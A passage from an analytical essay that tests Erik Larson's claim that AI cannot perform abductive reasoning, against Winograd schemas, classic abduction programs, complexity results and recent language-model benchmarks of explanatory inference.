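The last two results came from language models with extra training. Yet in April 2021, Dembski wrote in a summary of Larson's case that machines "do no better than chance" on these sentences, which was 17 months out of date. That November, the Mind Matters reporter who covered a talk by Larson wrote that computers have "an incredibly hard time" with such questions. In the reporter's example, a speaker praises what computers can do but warns the audience that "they will be sorry" if they bought a recent model, and "they" has to mean the audience.

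Davis and two of his co-authors, who had written or promoted many of the schemas, concluded that a machine could solve them without having common sense. In 37 of the 273 sentences, word associations give away the answer. For example, if a tree has gone through a roof and "it" needs to be repaired, "it" is probably the roof, since people seldom repair trees. But a program that got those 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57 per cent, so these associations cannot explain a score of 90 per cent. Yanai Elazar and colleagues offered further explanations, including lenient scoring and training data that contained relevant knowledge and reasoning. When they corrected for such factors, the scores of existing models dropped significantly.

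Later research has produced similar findings. WinoGrande, a larger set of about 44,000 problems, became a standard test of new language models. *WinoWhat* (2025) reworded its sentences so that the blank came at the end, and every model tested did worse. Memorised sentences did not fully explain the drop. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) examined whether good scores on WinoGrande and three similar tests predict performance on eight other tasks. Across 23 models of modest size, the scores consistently predicted performance on only a few, chiefly working out what a character wrongly believes and judging whether events in a story are physically plausible. They were poor predictors of how well a model recognises sarcasm. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) found that older programs built to resolve references do badly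 on Winograd schemas but beat language models on certain pronouns from real texts.

Larson can fairly say that passing the test does not prove a machine has common sense, but he can no longer use the schemas as evidence that machines lack it, as he once did. The history also counts against his view that learning from data could not handle ambiguous language. Programs with hand-written knowledge did no better than chance in the 2016 contest, and learning from data produced the later scores.

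### Watson and the case against hybrids

Larson writes that systems combining rules and learning also "fall short of general understanding". His main example is Watson, the IBM system that beat champion players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers to a clue, scored each one against many kinds of evidence, and ranked them using weights it had learned from past questions. In a loose sense it generated hypotheses and selected among them. But a quiz clue has a known answer, which somebody has usually written down, so Watson could find candidates largely by searching.

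David Ferrucci, who led the Watson team, also thought that statistics left something out. His slides on the Chariot Solutions website (2016) contrast induction from big data, which gives predictions that nobody can explain, with an approach that needs less data and gives reasons, such as an account of how the housing bubble led to a recession. Ferrucci classed the second approach as deduction, where Larson would have called for abduction.

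Watson's limits show only that one combination of deduction and induction fell short. Larson concludes that every combination does, relying on his claim that deduction, induction and abduction are formally distinct. In the book, according to The Critic's reviewer, he calls it "a profound mistake" to hope that abduction will emerge from a large enough mixture of the other two.

### Whether two kinds of inference can yield a third

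Two distinct things can combine to produce a third. In logic, AND and NOT are different operations and neither reduces to the other, but together they produce OR, since "A or B" means the same as "not both not-A and not-B". This doesn't prove that deduction and induction can produce abduction, but it shows that Larson cannot rule it out just by pointing out that these kinds of inference are distinct.

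Larson also moves too quickly from forms of inference to machines. A logical form describes how premises support a conclusion, but it gives no information about which machines could reach that conclusion. Peirce's guess about which bag the white beans came from has the same support whether a philosopher or a computer made it. Kocijan and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the Winograd schemas. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve the pronouns because people use it to do so, and they came to see this as a mistake.

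Machine learning is inductive because a system adjusts itself to fit examples. Once trained, though, it computes a function from inputs to outputs, and that function need not be an induction. For example, a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two adjustable weights, *v* and *w*, might output *va* + *wb*. If it is trained on 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 1 = 5, the only weights that fit both sums are *v* = 1 and *w* = 1, so it learns to add. Given 37 and 48, it will then return 85, although that sum was not in its data. This answer follows deductively from the rules of arithmetic, so no future case could overturn it, as one might overturn a generalisation from past sums. Inductive training has therefore produced a machine that gives the answers of a deduction, so the fact that training is inductive cannot by itself prevent it from producing a machine that gives the answers of an abduction.

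Hasselberger, who is not optimistic about AI, writes in The New Atlantis that one could imagine training an algorithm to do abductive tasks, such as working out what an ambiguous sentence means, because they have well-defined goals. He was arguing that much of human life, such as conversation or friendship, has no such goal. If he is right, abduction is one of the easier parts of common sense to train.

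The Critic's reviewer takes Larson's side. He thinks the hope for emergence rests on a belief that everything complex is made of simple parts, which may hold for matter but not for minds. We can split "it's raining, so I'll take my umbrella" into smaller thoughts, such as "rain makes things wet", but nobody knows how to split the concept of wetness. This would be a serious problem for a programmer who had to write out the pieces by hand. But training does not require anyone to know what the pieces are, so the reviewer would need another reason to think training could not find them.

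### What training does not guarantee

Larson has a better reply, which the adding network illustrates. The network learned to add because its designer had chosen a formula that could do little else. With a more flexible formula, training might have ended up with *a* + *b* + (*a* − 2)(*a* − 4). The last part is zero whenever *a* is 2 or 4, so this formula also fits both examples, but for 37 and 48 it gives 1,240. The two examples give no reason to prefer either formula. People can catch this error because they know the right answers in arithmetic, but nobody has a theory of what the right answers are in general for abduction. This is why Larson writes that the field "needs a fundamental theory of abduction". Without one, nobody can be sure that training will find a function that explains things well, or that the function will still work outside the data.

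Something like this happens in real language models. In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive there to wash my car? Many assistants recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five consistently answered correctly. The relevance problem reappeared even though the necessary fact was surely somewhere in the models' training data.

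Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model may correctly answer "drive" either because the car must be at the car wash or because the model tends to recommend driving in general. To tell these apart, they changed one detail to remove the hidden requirement, for example by making the errand to buy a gift card at the car wash. A model that had answered "drive" because of the requirement should now switch to "walk". GPT-OSS-120B got the original question right mainly because it had little tendency to recommend walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

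They then wrote 100 such pairs about everyday situations and tested ten models released in 2025 and 2026. Their selectivity score is the rate at which a model chooses the cautious action (driving, in this case) when the requirement applies, minus the rate when the requirement is absent. A model that always chose driving would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement absent | Selectivity |
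|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes when the requirement applied, so an ordinary test would have ranked it first. The paired test ranked it fourth because it often acted on requirements that were not there. Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, though the human figure is slightly inflated because the pairs were chosen using the same ratings.

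These results support Larson's warning that a system can answer familiar questions correctly without having learned the right function, but not his claim that such systems are "always doomed to fail". All ten models responded to a requirement that nobody had stated, and the best did so about as reliably as people, although no one had given it a theory of relevance. People have no such theory either, and evolution produced them without one. The lack of a theory is a reason to test each system on cases unlike its training data, and the results of those tests cannot be deduced in advance.

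## Earlier programs for abduction

Harry Pople published a method for mechanising abduction in 1973, intended for medical diagnosis, and many others followed. Their programs produce explanations, which seems to conflict with Larson's premise that no one knows how to program abduction. Whether they refute it depends on how much of the work a person has to do before the program starts.

### Abductive logic programming

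In the 1980s and 1990s researchers extended logic programming, a form of rule-based programming, to abduction. Kakas, Kowalski and Toni, in *The Role of Abduction in Logic Programming*, define the task as follows. The program has a theory T (its facts and rules), an observation O and a list of assumptions it may make. It looks for a set D of assumptions from the list that meets two conditions:

1. T and D together entail O, so the observation must be true if they are.
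2. T and D together are consistent.

The list keeps out useless explanations. Without it, "the street is wet" would meet both conditions as an explanation of itself.

The wet street from TechTalks takes five lines:

1. The street is wet if it rained.
2. The street is wet if a tanker washed it.
3. The pavement is wet if it rained.
4. The pavement is dry.
5. The pavement cannot be both wet and dry.

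The permitted assumptions are "it rained" and "a tanker washed the street". The program works backwards from the observation that the street is wet. Rain would explain this, by line 1. An ordinary logic program would look for proof that it rained, find none and abandon that explanation. The abductive program instead assumes that it rained, because this is a permitted assumption, and checks for contradictions. Line 3 implies that the pavement would then be wet too, but lines 4 and 5 rule that out, so the program drops rain and tries line 2. Assuming that a tanker washed the street leads to no contradiction, so the program proposes that explanation. If someone adds that the tanker never left the depot, the program withdraws it.

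Suppose a burst fire hydrant wet the street. The program cannot produce this explanation, because burst hydrants are not on its list of permitted assumptions. Kakas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, saying they assume the list is "always given".

Often several explanations qualify. If nobody had looked at the pavement, rain and the tanker would each qualify, and so would the two together. The program can discard the combination, because either cause is enough alone. To choose between rain and the tanker, it could request a fact that would distinguish them, such as the state of the pavement, or apply a ranking that the programmer wrote in advance.

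### Costs, coherence and probabilities

Other researchers gave their programs a way to score explanations. Jerry Hobbs and his colleagues at SRI International did this for programs that interpret text. Hobbs's *Abduction in Natural Language Understanding* gives two sentences that have the same grammar but that readers interpret differently. In "John drove down the street in a car", John is in the car, but in "John drove down a street in Chicago", the street is in Chicago.

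The group published its method, weighted abduction, in 1993. The program looks for the set of assumptions with the lowest total cost from which the text would follow. Each statement in the text has a number, called its cost, which is added to the total if the program accepts the statement without explanation. Each rule has weights that set the cost of explaining the statement instead. Suppose Sam patted his pockets at the till and then left his groceries behind. Each of these facts costs 10 to accept unexplained, and assuming a forgotten wallet to explain either one costs 1.2 times as much, or 12. The program would not make that assumption to explain the patting alone, because 12 is more than 10. But a single forgotten wallet explains both facts and is counted only once, so the total is 12 instead of 20, and the program assumes that Sam forgot his wallet.

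The philosopher Paul Thagard, who has more recently tested ChatGPT's explanations, took a different approach in 1989 with a program called ECHO. It represents each hypothesis and each piece of evidence as a unit in a network. A positive link joins a hypothesis to whatever it explains, and a negative link joins hypotheses that compete. Each unit has an activation *a* between −1 and 1. At every step the program adds up the activations of a unit's neighbours, each multiplied by the strength of the link, to get a net input *n*. It then updates the unit, with *d* as a small rate of decay:

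- if *n* is positive, the new activation is *a*(1 − *d*) + *n*(1 − *a*);
- otherwise, it is *a*(1 − *d*) + *n*(*a* + 1).

The updates continue until the network settles, and the program accepts the hypotheses whose activation is positive. In the street example, the tanker explains both the wet street and the dry pavement, while rain explains only the wet street. If explanatory links have strength 0.04, the link between the two hypotheses has strength −0.06, *d* is 0.05, and each piece of evidence gets a constant input of 0.05 for having been observed, then the tanker settles at about 0.52 and rain at about −0.15.

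Thagard ran ECHO on historical disputes, and it ranked Lavoisier's oxygen theory above phlogiston and Darwin's theory above creation. But Thagard took the hypotheses and evidence from Lavoisier's and Darwin's own writings, which makes the results less impressive.

Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s, although TechTalks introduces them in its account of the 2010s. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows between them, usually from causes to effects, and a table for each variable that gives its probability for every state of the variables pointing to it. Using Bayes' rule, a program can find the most probable explanation, which is the likeliest combination of values for the unobserved variables. With rain and the tanker as possible causes, there are four combinations, since either, both or neither may have happened. The program compares all four, so it does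 not have to assume exactly one cause.

The four approaches divide the work between person and program in similar ways.

| | A person supplies | The program works out |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive logic programming | Facts, rules and the permitted assumptions | Which assumptions entail the observation without contradiction |
| Weighted abduction | Rules, weights and costs | The cheapest assumptions that account for the text |
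| ECHO | Hypotheses, evidence, and what explains or competes with what | Which hypotheses to accept together |
| Bayesian networks | Variables, and usually the arrows; probabilities, or data to estimate them from | The most probable combination of causes |

Some programs of this kind did expert work. *Abductive Inference* (1994), a book edited by John and Susan Josephson, describes a series of diagnostic systems, including RED, which identified antibodies in a patient's blood from how the blood reacted with test cells. A patient may have several antibodies at once, so RED had to assemble a combination that accounted for all the reactions and then remove any antibody the explanation did not need. Legg (1995), reviewing the book, explains that programmers hard-wired the assembly strategy of the first machines. A later one, PEIRCE, could choose how best to improve its current hypothesis while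 working on a problem, though people still supplied the medical knowledge.

### How hard the search is

If some combination of the permitted assumptions provides an explanation, a program can always find it by trying every combination. A computer testing a billion combinations a second would need about a second for 30 assumptions and about 37 years for 60. For most kinds of abduction, there is almost certainly no cleverer method that always avoids this growth in running time.

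Tom Bylander and colleagues showed in 1991 that finding the most plausible combination of hypotheses that explains all the data is NP-hard in general. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for many other problems for which none is known, from scheduling to circuit design. Bylander and colleagues traced the difficulty to hypotheses that exclude each other, hypotheses that cancel each other's effects, and the requirement to find the most plausible combination instead of any that explains the data.

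The logical version is no easier. According to *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010), Bart Selman and Hector Levesque showed in 1990 that it is NP-hard even with Horn clauses, which are simple rules that let computers make deductions very quickly. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob determined the complexity of the general case in 1995. With unrestricted rules, the problem is harder still, because even checking one proposed explanation can take impractically long.

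*New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) lists exceptions, including sets of rules that state only what follows from what, and never that two things exclude each other. But *What Makes Propositional Abduction Tractable* concludes that no interesting class of problems is easy, because a fast method essentially requires rules that cannot express both causal links and conflicts between hypotheses. An engineer diagnosing a flooded tank needs both, since a valve stuck open would cause the flood and the same valve cannot also be stuck shut.

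These results imply that no program can be both fast and correct on every abduction problem, unless most theorists are wrong about NP-hard problems. Abduction can still be programmed, since each result defines the task exactly and, for each definition, some program would get the right answer given enough time. The results also concern the worst cases, and many practical problems are much easier. Larson calls the intractability of attempts to extend deduction "one clue that the approach itself is wrong". But checking whether a set of ordinary logical statements is consistent is also NP-hard, and chip designers routinely use programs that do it for very large sets. People presumably cannot solve NP-hard problems quickly either, so they must rely on shortcuts that sometimes fail, and programs can use such shortcuts too.

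### Whether these programs perform abduction

Larson doesn't accept these efforts as real abduction. In his book, he describes an inference in abductive logic programming as a deduction from the theory to the conditional that if the explanation is true, so is the observation. He calls this a "fancy way of eliminating the conjectural nature of abductions" and says it explains why the work has largely been abandoned. He told TechTalks that such programs were "reformulations of logic programming, which is a variant of deduction". He considers Bayesian networks variants of induction and "abduction in name only".

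He is right that the theory entails the conditional. The five lines about the street entail that if a tanker washed the street, the street is wet. But the program outputs that a tanker washed the street, which the five lines do not entail and which may be false. The program uses deduction to check this explanation, which remains a conjecture. Since abduction affirms the consequent, Larson asks, "How do we incorporate bad rules?" One answer is abductive logic programming, which runs good rules backwards and allows the result to be withdrawn. The complexity results also suggest that abduction is more than deduction under a new name, because with Horn clauses abduction is NP-hard, while deduction is easy.

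Calling Bayesian networks induction is also inaccurate. An expert can set a network's probabilities from her own judgment, without a set of past cases, and the program can then infer the cause of a single event, for example that a tanker wet the street. That conclusion is an abduction, though the program calculates it deductively from the probabilities. Estimating the probabilities from records would be induction, so one program can use all three kinds of inference. Larson also relies on Pearl's complaint that machine learning only fits curves to data and cannot answer questions about why things happen. Pearl's remedy was to give the machine a model of causes, and a Bayesian network whose arrows stand for causes is part of such a model.

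Larson makes a stronger point when he asks how all the necessary knowledge would get into the theory, a problem Cyc also faced. In one of his examples, the fire department comes to shut off a broken hydrant on a cloudless day, and a system that knows nothing about hydrants cannot explain why the street is wet. But a system that links fire departments with hydrants might wrongly infer that a hydrant has broken when a downpour has flooded several parks and someone has called the fire department. Weights or probabilities could correct this particular mistake, but somebody would have to supply them.

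Larson is less careful in describing what is missing. He writes that the "core problem" of automating abduction is selection, and lists rain, a fire hydrant, sprinklers, Super Soakers, a tsunami and so on as possible causes of wet streets. If the sky is cloudless, a reasoner should ignore rain and pick the most relevant of the others. Larson writes that "No one has a clue how to do this", but that is wrong for the five causes he names. A logic program would discard rain if it had one more line ruling out rain when the sky is cloudless, and a Bayesian network could rank the rest. The difficulty is that the list is open-ended, and none of the four approaches offers a way to extend it. The Independent Institute's reviewer calls this kind of open-ended choice "a programming nightmare".

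Larson could have made his claim more exact by using a distinction he borrows from the novelist and semiotician Umberto Eco. Undercoded abduction selects among rules and facts the reasoner already has, while creative abduction introduces a new idea. Working out what a pronoun refers to is undercoded abduction. Newton's theory of gravity was creative, because he had to give an old word a new meaning to state it. The programs of the 1980s and 1990s performed undercoded abduction in areas small enough for someone to describe.

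Later work has not changed this much. Sood and colleagues report that abductive logic programming does well at diagnosis but struggles with open-ended problems. They cite work from 2018 on diagnosis, so researchers have not entirely abandoned the method. The team also searched the proceedings of the main conference on computational creativity from 2010 to 2024, where creative abduction ought to appear. Only 14 papers contained the relevant words, and some of those used "abduction" to mean kidnapping in stories. Six described systems that used abduction or encouraged it in their users, and the review concludes that existing programs do not adequately address creative hypothesis generation. The search may have missed some programs, because many solve abductive problems without being described as abductive.

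### Hypotheses that nobody listed

Program induction is a harder case for Larson's argument because nobody has to list the hypotheses. A person supplies a programming language and some data, and the computer searches for a program that reproduces the data. Every program in the language, including those no one has thought of, is a hypothesis about how the data arose.

Many programs will fit the data, so the search needs a way to prefer one hypothesis to another. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed giving a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so each additional bit halves its weight. Suppose the data are 1, 4, 9 and 16, that a program for squaring successive numbers takes 10 bits, and that a program that stores these four numbers takes 25 bits. The squaring program has 2^15, or 32,768, times the weight of the other, and it predicts that the next number is 25.

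Solomonoff's full scheme covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, but no computer can carry it out, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish running. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a practical variant that divides running time among the candidate programs and gives shorter ones more of it. It will eventually find a program that reproduces the data, if one exists and can be checked. But the time needed roughly doubles with each bit of program length, and there are about 10^30 possible programs of 100 bits.

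Larson could reply that this is induction, as the name suggests. But the program that the search finds may describe a hidden process behind the data, as an explanation does. Kakas and colleagues note that their two conditions are not enough to distinguish abduction from inductive generalisation, and the list of permitted assumptions is partly meant to do this. If Larson rejects programs with a list because someone else did the creative work, and programs without one because they perform induction, then no program could count as performing abduction.

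Larson's better reply is that search is too slow. He told TechTalks that it "won't scale into commonsense or abductive inference" without a revolution in thinking about inference. Going through every possible program generates hypotheses, but it does not solve Peirce's puzzle of how people reach good ones after so few guesses. The puzzle would remain even if computers were a million times faster, because they could then find programs only about 20 bits longer.

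Some researchers have used learning to improve the order of the guesses. DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, trains a neural network to predict which programs are worth trying first for a given problem. It also takes useful pieces from programs that worked and adds them to its language, so a program that was too long to find before becomes short enough to find. From examples, it rediscovered several formulas in physics, including laws of Newton and Coulomb. This falls well short of what Newton did, because the researchers chose the quantities in each problem and DreamCoder did not have to come up with the idea of force or electric charge. But it built concepts that nobody had put in its language, and it did so by combining search with learning, which Larson had said could not lead to abduction.

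## How language models score on tests of abduction

Researchers can test some of Larson's claims by giving language models puzzling observations and scoring the explanations they choose or write. Tests where the model chooses an explanation from a list are relevant to his claims about everyday language, and tests where it writes its own are relevant to his claim about hypothesis generation. No score can confirm his claim that induction will never yield abduction, because later systems might do better. If a model does well, Larson can still deny that it performed abduction.

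### Stories with a missing middle

Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues published one of the first such tests, *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, in 2020, a year before Larson's book. Each question gives two observations from an everyday story and two hypotheses about what happened in between. In an invented example, Priya hangs her washing in the garden in the morning, and in the evening she washes all of it again. One hypothesis is that the wind blew the washing into the mud, and the other is that it dried quickly in the sun. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* reports that the language model the team trained chose the right hypothesis 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 91.4 per cent for people. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model's score was closer to chance than to the human score.

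That gap fitted Larson's argument when his book came out, but it soon narrowed. Sood and colleagues gave the same test to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, without training it on the task or giving it examples, and it scored 86.2 per cent. They called the result only indicative, because the model's training data might have included the questions.

In September 2023, Dembski ran the informal test that changed his mind about Larson's case. He first gave GPT-4 two explanations and asked which was better. It did well, but colleagues pointed out that he had done the hard part himself by supplying the explanations. The next day he gave GPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard a story without any explanations. In the story, Fred, a concert pianist, is playing in his friend Joe's bar when something forces him to stop. The customers look on, bemused. Joe puts a gun to Fred's head, Fred thanks him and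 resumes playing, and nobody finds this strange.

Dembski's intended explanation was that Fred had hiccups and Joe scared them away. GPT-4 suggested that Fred had a rare condition that made him freeze, that only a jolt of fear could release him, and that Joe and the customers knew this. Dembski then asked whether the word "hiccups" led to a better explanation. GPT-4 answered that it did and cited the folk remedy of frightening someone to cure hiccups. Bard first suggested that Joe was protecting Fred or encouraging him to express himself. Even with the hint, its answer included the question of why Joe thought a gun was the best way to help. When Dembski tried Bard again a month later, it suggested that the hiccups were a metaphor for Fred's creativity.

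In *Inferring the Best Explanation Using Artificial Intelligence*, the version of his account published by Mind Matters, Dembski writes that it is hard to deny that such inferences are "within ChatGPT's ability". But the test used a single story, and he gave away the hypothesis by saying "hiccups", so the second answer shows only that GPT-4 could recognise a good explanation. The first answer is better evidence, because GPT-4 proposed without help that the gun was a remedy that worked by frightening Fred, and missed only the ailment. Bard's failure gives Larson little support, since both chatbots came from machine learning and his argument applies equally to both.

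A colleague of Dembski's suggested that GPT-4 might succeed by considering far more hypotheses than people can and weighing them in a roughly Bayesian way, much as chess programs win by examining millions more positions. Dembski added that people would then be the more impressive reasoners, because they manage with much less information. Neither tested the idea. If it is right, a model can avoid Larson's problem of the open-ended list of hypotheses in many everyday cases, because it has learned a very long list from text. It would still need another way to reach an explanation that nobody had written down.

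*Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?* (Thagard, 2024) proposed benchmarks for creating and evaluating hypotheses and tried them on ChatGPT. Thagard, the philosopher who built ECHO, concluded that ChatGPT could do both in many domains, though only with words and images. ECHO had needed a person to supply every hypothesis. Thagard also rejected claims that such models are incapable of causal reasoning, understanding or creativity.

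In 2021 Thagard gave the leading AI systems low ratings and expected the gaps in their abilities to take centuries to fill. "I have never been so wrong so fast," Thagard (2026) writes in *AI Boom or Doom?*, a draft book that includes the benchmark study as a chapter. His verdict is still one expert's view of one product, but more recent studies have used larger question sets and fixed scoring rules.

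### Abduction as a rearranged syllogism

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, March 2026) appears to show that language models are bad at abduction. The study uses Peirce's early account of abduction and has 216 questions like his bean example. One question gives the rule that all things that were in the bag are white and the observation that these balls are white. The model has to choose among three answers: the balls were in the bag, they were not in the bag, or neither is a good explanation.

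The right answer to half the questions is "neither", and in these one of the other answers follows deductively from the premises. For example, if the rule is that all white things are in the bag, it follows that the white balls are in the bag. The study counts this as a deduction that explains nothing, so a model that picks it gets no credit.

Without worked examples, GPT-4 scored highest of the four models, with only 41.7 per cent. It correctly answered 90 of the 108 questions that had an explanation and none of the 108 where the answer was "neither". A program that always answered "neither" would have scored 50 per cent. But the instructions asked for the most plausible hypothesis, and it is reasonable to pick a statement that must be true. GPT-4's low score may therefore reflect how it understood the question more than its ability to explain things.

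Abe and colleagues also asked the models which conclusions followed deductively from the same kinds of premises. The table shows the results with no examples and with eight worked examples in the prompt.

| | Abduction, no examples | Abduction, eight examples | Deduction, no examples | Deduction, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.0% | 29.6% | 33.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | 41.7% | 28.7% | 72.2% | 95.8% |
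| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 28.7% | 43.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 75.5% | 53.2% | 84.7% |

When given examples, GPT-4 was nearly perfect at telling which premises had a valid conclusion. The abduction questions required the same distinction, but the examples made GPT-4 worse at them. Llama 3 70B learned from the examples and answered 63 per cent of the "neither" questions correctly. The models also did worse when the rule contradicted common sense. On the abduction questions without examples, GPT-4 scored 47 per cent when the rule agreed with common sense and 35 per cent when it did not.

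These results give Larson little support. A short conventional program could answer every question correctly by looking up the study's eight patterns of premises, so the test doesn't measure the part of abduction that nobody knows how to program. The study also limited each answer to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room for reasoning steps. Its version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, almost three years before the study appeared.

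### Choosing an explanation and producing one

In an April 2026 survey, Salimi and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on nine datasets, which ranged from everyday stories and medical diagnosis to murder mysteries and formal rules. Some tasks required models to choose an explanation and others to produce one, and the scoring varied with the task. One method counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, so a good explanation in different words can get a low score. Salimi and colleagues warn that higher accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model is inferring explanations. They also criticise existing tests for mostly asking a single question and presenting all the evidence at once, whereas a doctor or a detective has to find it.

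Some of the same researchers then built *AbductionBench*, a larger test that includes both kinds of situation (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026). They combined 27 existing datasets and tested eight language models on 50 questions from each. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, three of Google's open Gemma models and three of Alibaba's open Qwen models. In 21 of the datasets, the model gets all the evidence at the start.

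Two of the datasets, ART and e-CARE, have both a choosing task and a writing task. ART is Bhagavatula's collection of stories, and e-CARE is about everyday causes and effects.

| | Choosing one of two | Writing an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ART | 84.5% | 38.2% |
| e-CARE | 82.8% | 47.5% |

These are averages over all the systems tested. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, answered 94 per cent of the ART questions correctly, slightly above the 91.4 per cent that people scored in 2020. The two figures come from different samples of questions, but language models have closed most or all of the gap that existed when Larson was writing.

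The table exaggerates the drop from choosing to writing, though some drop is what one would expect if Larson is right that generating explanations is the hard part. With two options, a system that could answer 69 per cent of the questions and guessed the rest would score 84.5 per cent. For the writing task, a grader compares each answer with a single reference explanation. If the reference for Priya's washing were the wind, the grader could mark down an answer that birds had soiled the sheets, although it explains the story just as well. A further problem with the e-CARE comparison is that, in the original version of its writing task, the model gets both the cause and the effect and has to explain the connection between them rather than find a cause.

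AbductionBench also has no human scores for the writing tasks. People usually find it easier to recognise a good answer than to think of one, so they too would probably score lower when writing answers than when choosing them. Without knowing how much lower, nobody can say whether the models are especially weak at generating answers.

Choosing an answer can be easy when the story is short. Jev, a commercial system from TypeSafe AI, picks an answer from a list and gives a probability for each option, but writes no text. It scored 86.7 per cent on ART and 88 per cent on e-CARE, about as well as the large language models. On True Detective, a set of long mystery stories, it scored only 36 per cent, while the best language model scored 73.3 per cent. On detailed medical cases, it scored 50.7 per cent and the best model scored 74.7 per cent. A long mystery requires weighing many clues together,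 which is closer to the detective work Larson has in mind than picking one of two endings. The best models do this fairly well when they are given a list of possible answers.

Salimi and colleagues also compared direct answers with answers that followed a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Chain of thought helped most when finding the explanation required linking several premises. It raised one small Qwen model's score on NeuLR, a set of logic problems, from 13.3 to 68 per cent. But it often lowered scores on open-ended tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna's score fell from 76.7 to 64.7 per cent on a test of proposing mechanisms in materials and battery research. Within each dataset, longer chains were associated with lower accuracy, possibly because models write more on harder questions.

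A second model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 1 on whether the right explanation stayed under consideration. Chains that ended in a correct answer averaged 0.36, and those that ended in a wrong one averaged 0.16. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a model that gives the right answer must have considered it at some point. But the low average for the failures suggests that the right explanation was often missing from the candidates, as in van Fraassen's "best of a bad lot" objection. This evidence is weak, since the written text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

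### When the model has to look for evidence

Peirce thought of abduction as the first step of an inquiry, before the investigator works out what to check and checks it. A test can include those later steps if what the model learns depends on the questions it asks.

Elenchos, from July 2026, tests abduction using formal systems. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) give a model the rules of a system such as the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function, and access to a second version whose rules may have changed. The model has to determine which rules, if any, have changed.

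As an analogy, suppose someone has altered one of a calculator's rules, so that 2 × (3 + 4) gives 10 instead of 14. Anyone who knows arithmetic can see that the answer is wrong, but the calculator may be ignoring brackets or subtracting 4 from every answer. Entering (3 + 4) × 2 would distinguish these explanations, because the calculator would give 11 if it ignores brackets and 10 if it subtracts 4.

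Steiglechner and colleagues found that models often detected that a system had changed but had difficulty identifying the rule responsible. When several changes interacted, the models often found only some of them. Letting the models reason more helped only modestly, a finding the researchers call preliminary.

Models that notice a surprise but cannot explain it seem to fit Larson's prediction, though Elenchos does not test the open-ended situations he stressed, where nobody can list the hypotheses. It has a finite set of possible changes that the model knows in advance, so AbductionBench's appendix classifies it as a selection task. The models have trouble choosing useful tests and working out the combined effect of several changes. These are real weaknesses, but a conventional program could in principle overcome them by trying every change on the list.

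AbductionBench has five datasets in which the model gathers evidence. In three of them, it questions a patient or examiner played by GPT-4o-mini. In DDXPlus, it also diagnoses a patient, but the answers come from a recorded questionnaire. In Cloud-OpsBench, it uses diagnostic tools to find a fault in a cloud computing system and must name both the fault type and the component. In a sixth dataset, AthenaBench, evidence about a cyberattack arrives in a fixed order, and the model names the likely attackers after each instalment. The table shows direct answers only. It also includes MedCaseReasoning, a diagnosis task in which the model has all the evidence from the start.

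| | How the evidence arrives | Average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCaseReasoning | All at once | 34.8% | 62% |
| VivaBench | The model asks for it | 34.2% | 58% |
| DDXPlus, choosing one diagnosis | The model asks for it | 32.5% | 44% |
| MedQDx | The model asks for it | 28.8% | 40% |
| Med-Inquire | The model asks for it | 17.5% | 44% |
| Cloud-OpsBench | The model asks for it | 2.8% | 10% |
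| AthenaBench | In instalments | 19.8% | 44% |

Salimi and colleagues call the interactive and instalment tasks the hardest, and most of the scores on them are low. On Cloud-OpsBench, four of the eight models found no faults. But the medical results are less clear. The models did about as well on VivaBench, where they had to ask for the evidence, as on MedCaseReasoning, where they had it from the start, and Gemini-3.8-Flash did slightly better on VivaBench. Another diagnosis task that presents all the evidence at once, based on the television series *House M.D.*, had an average score of 26.2 per cent, lower than three of the interactive tasks. The datasets differ in their patients and difficulty, so these figures don't measure how much harder it is to gather evidence than to receive it. Researchers would have to present the same cases both ways to measure that.

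The researchers also switched off the models' built-in reasoning for the interactive and instalment tasks, or set it to the minimum for Gemini-3.8-Flash, which has no off setting. These results therefore do not show how reasoning models perform when they can reason before each question. Each model attempted each case only once, and with 50 cases, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. This might explain why one of the smallest models scored 44 per cent on DDXPlus and GPT-5.6-Luna only 32.

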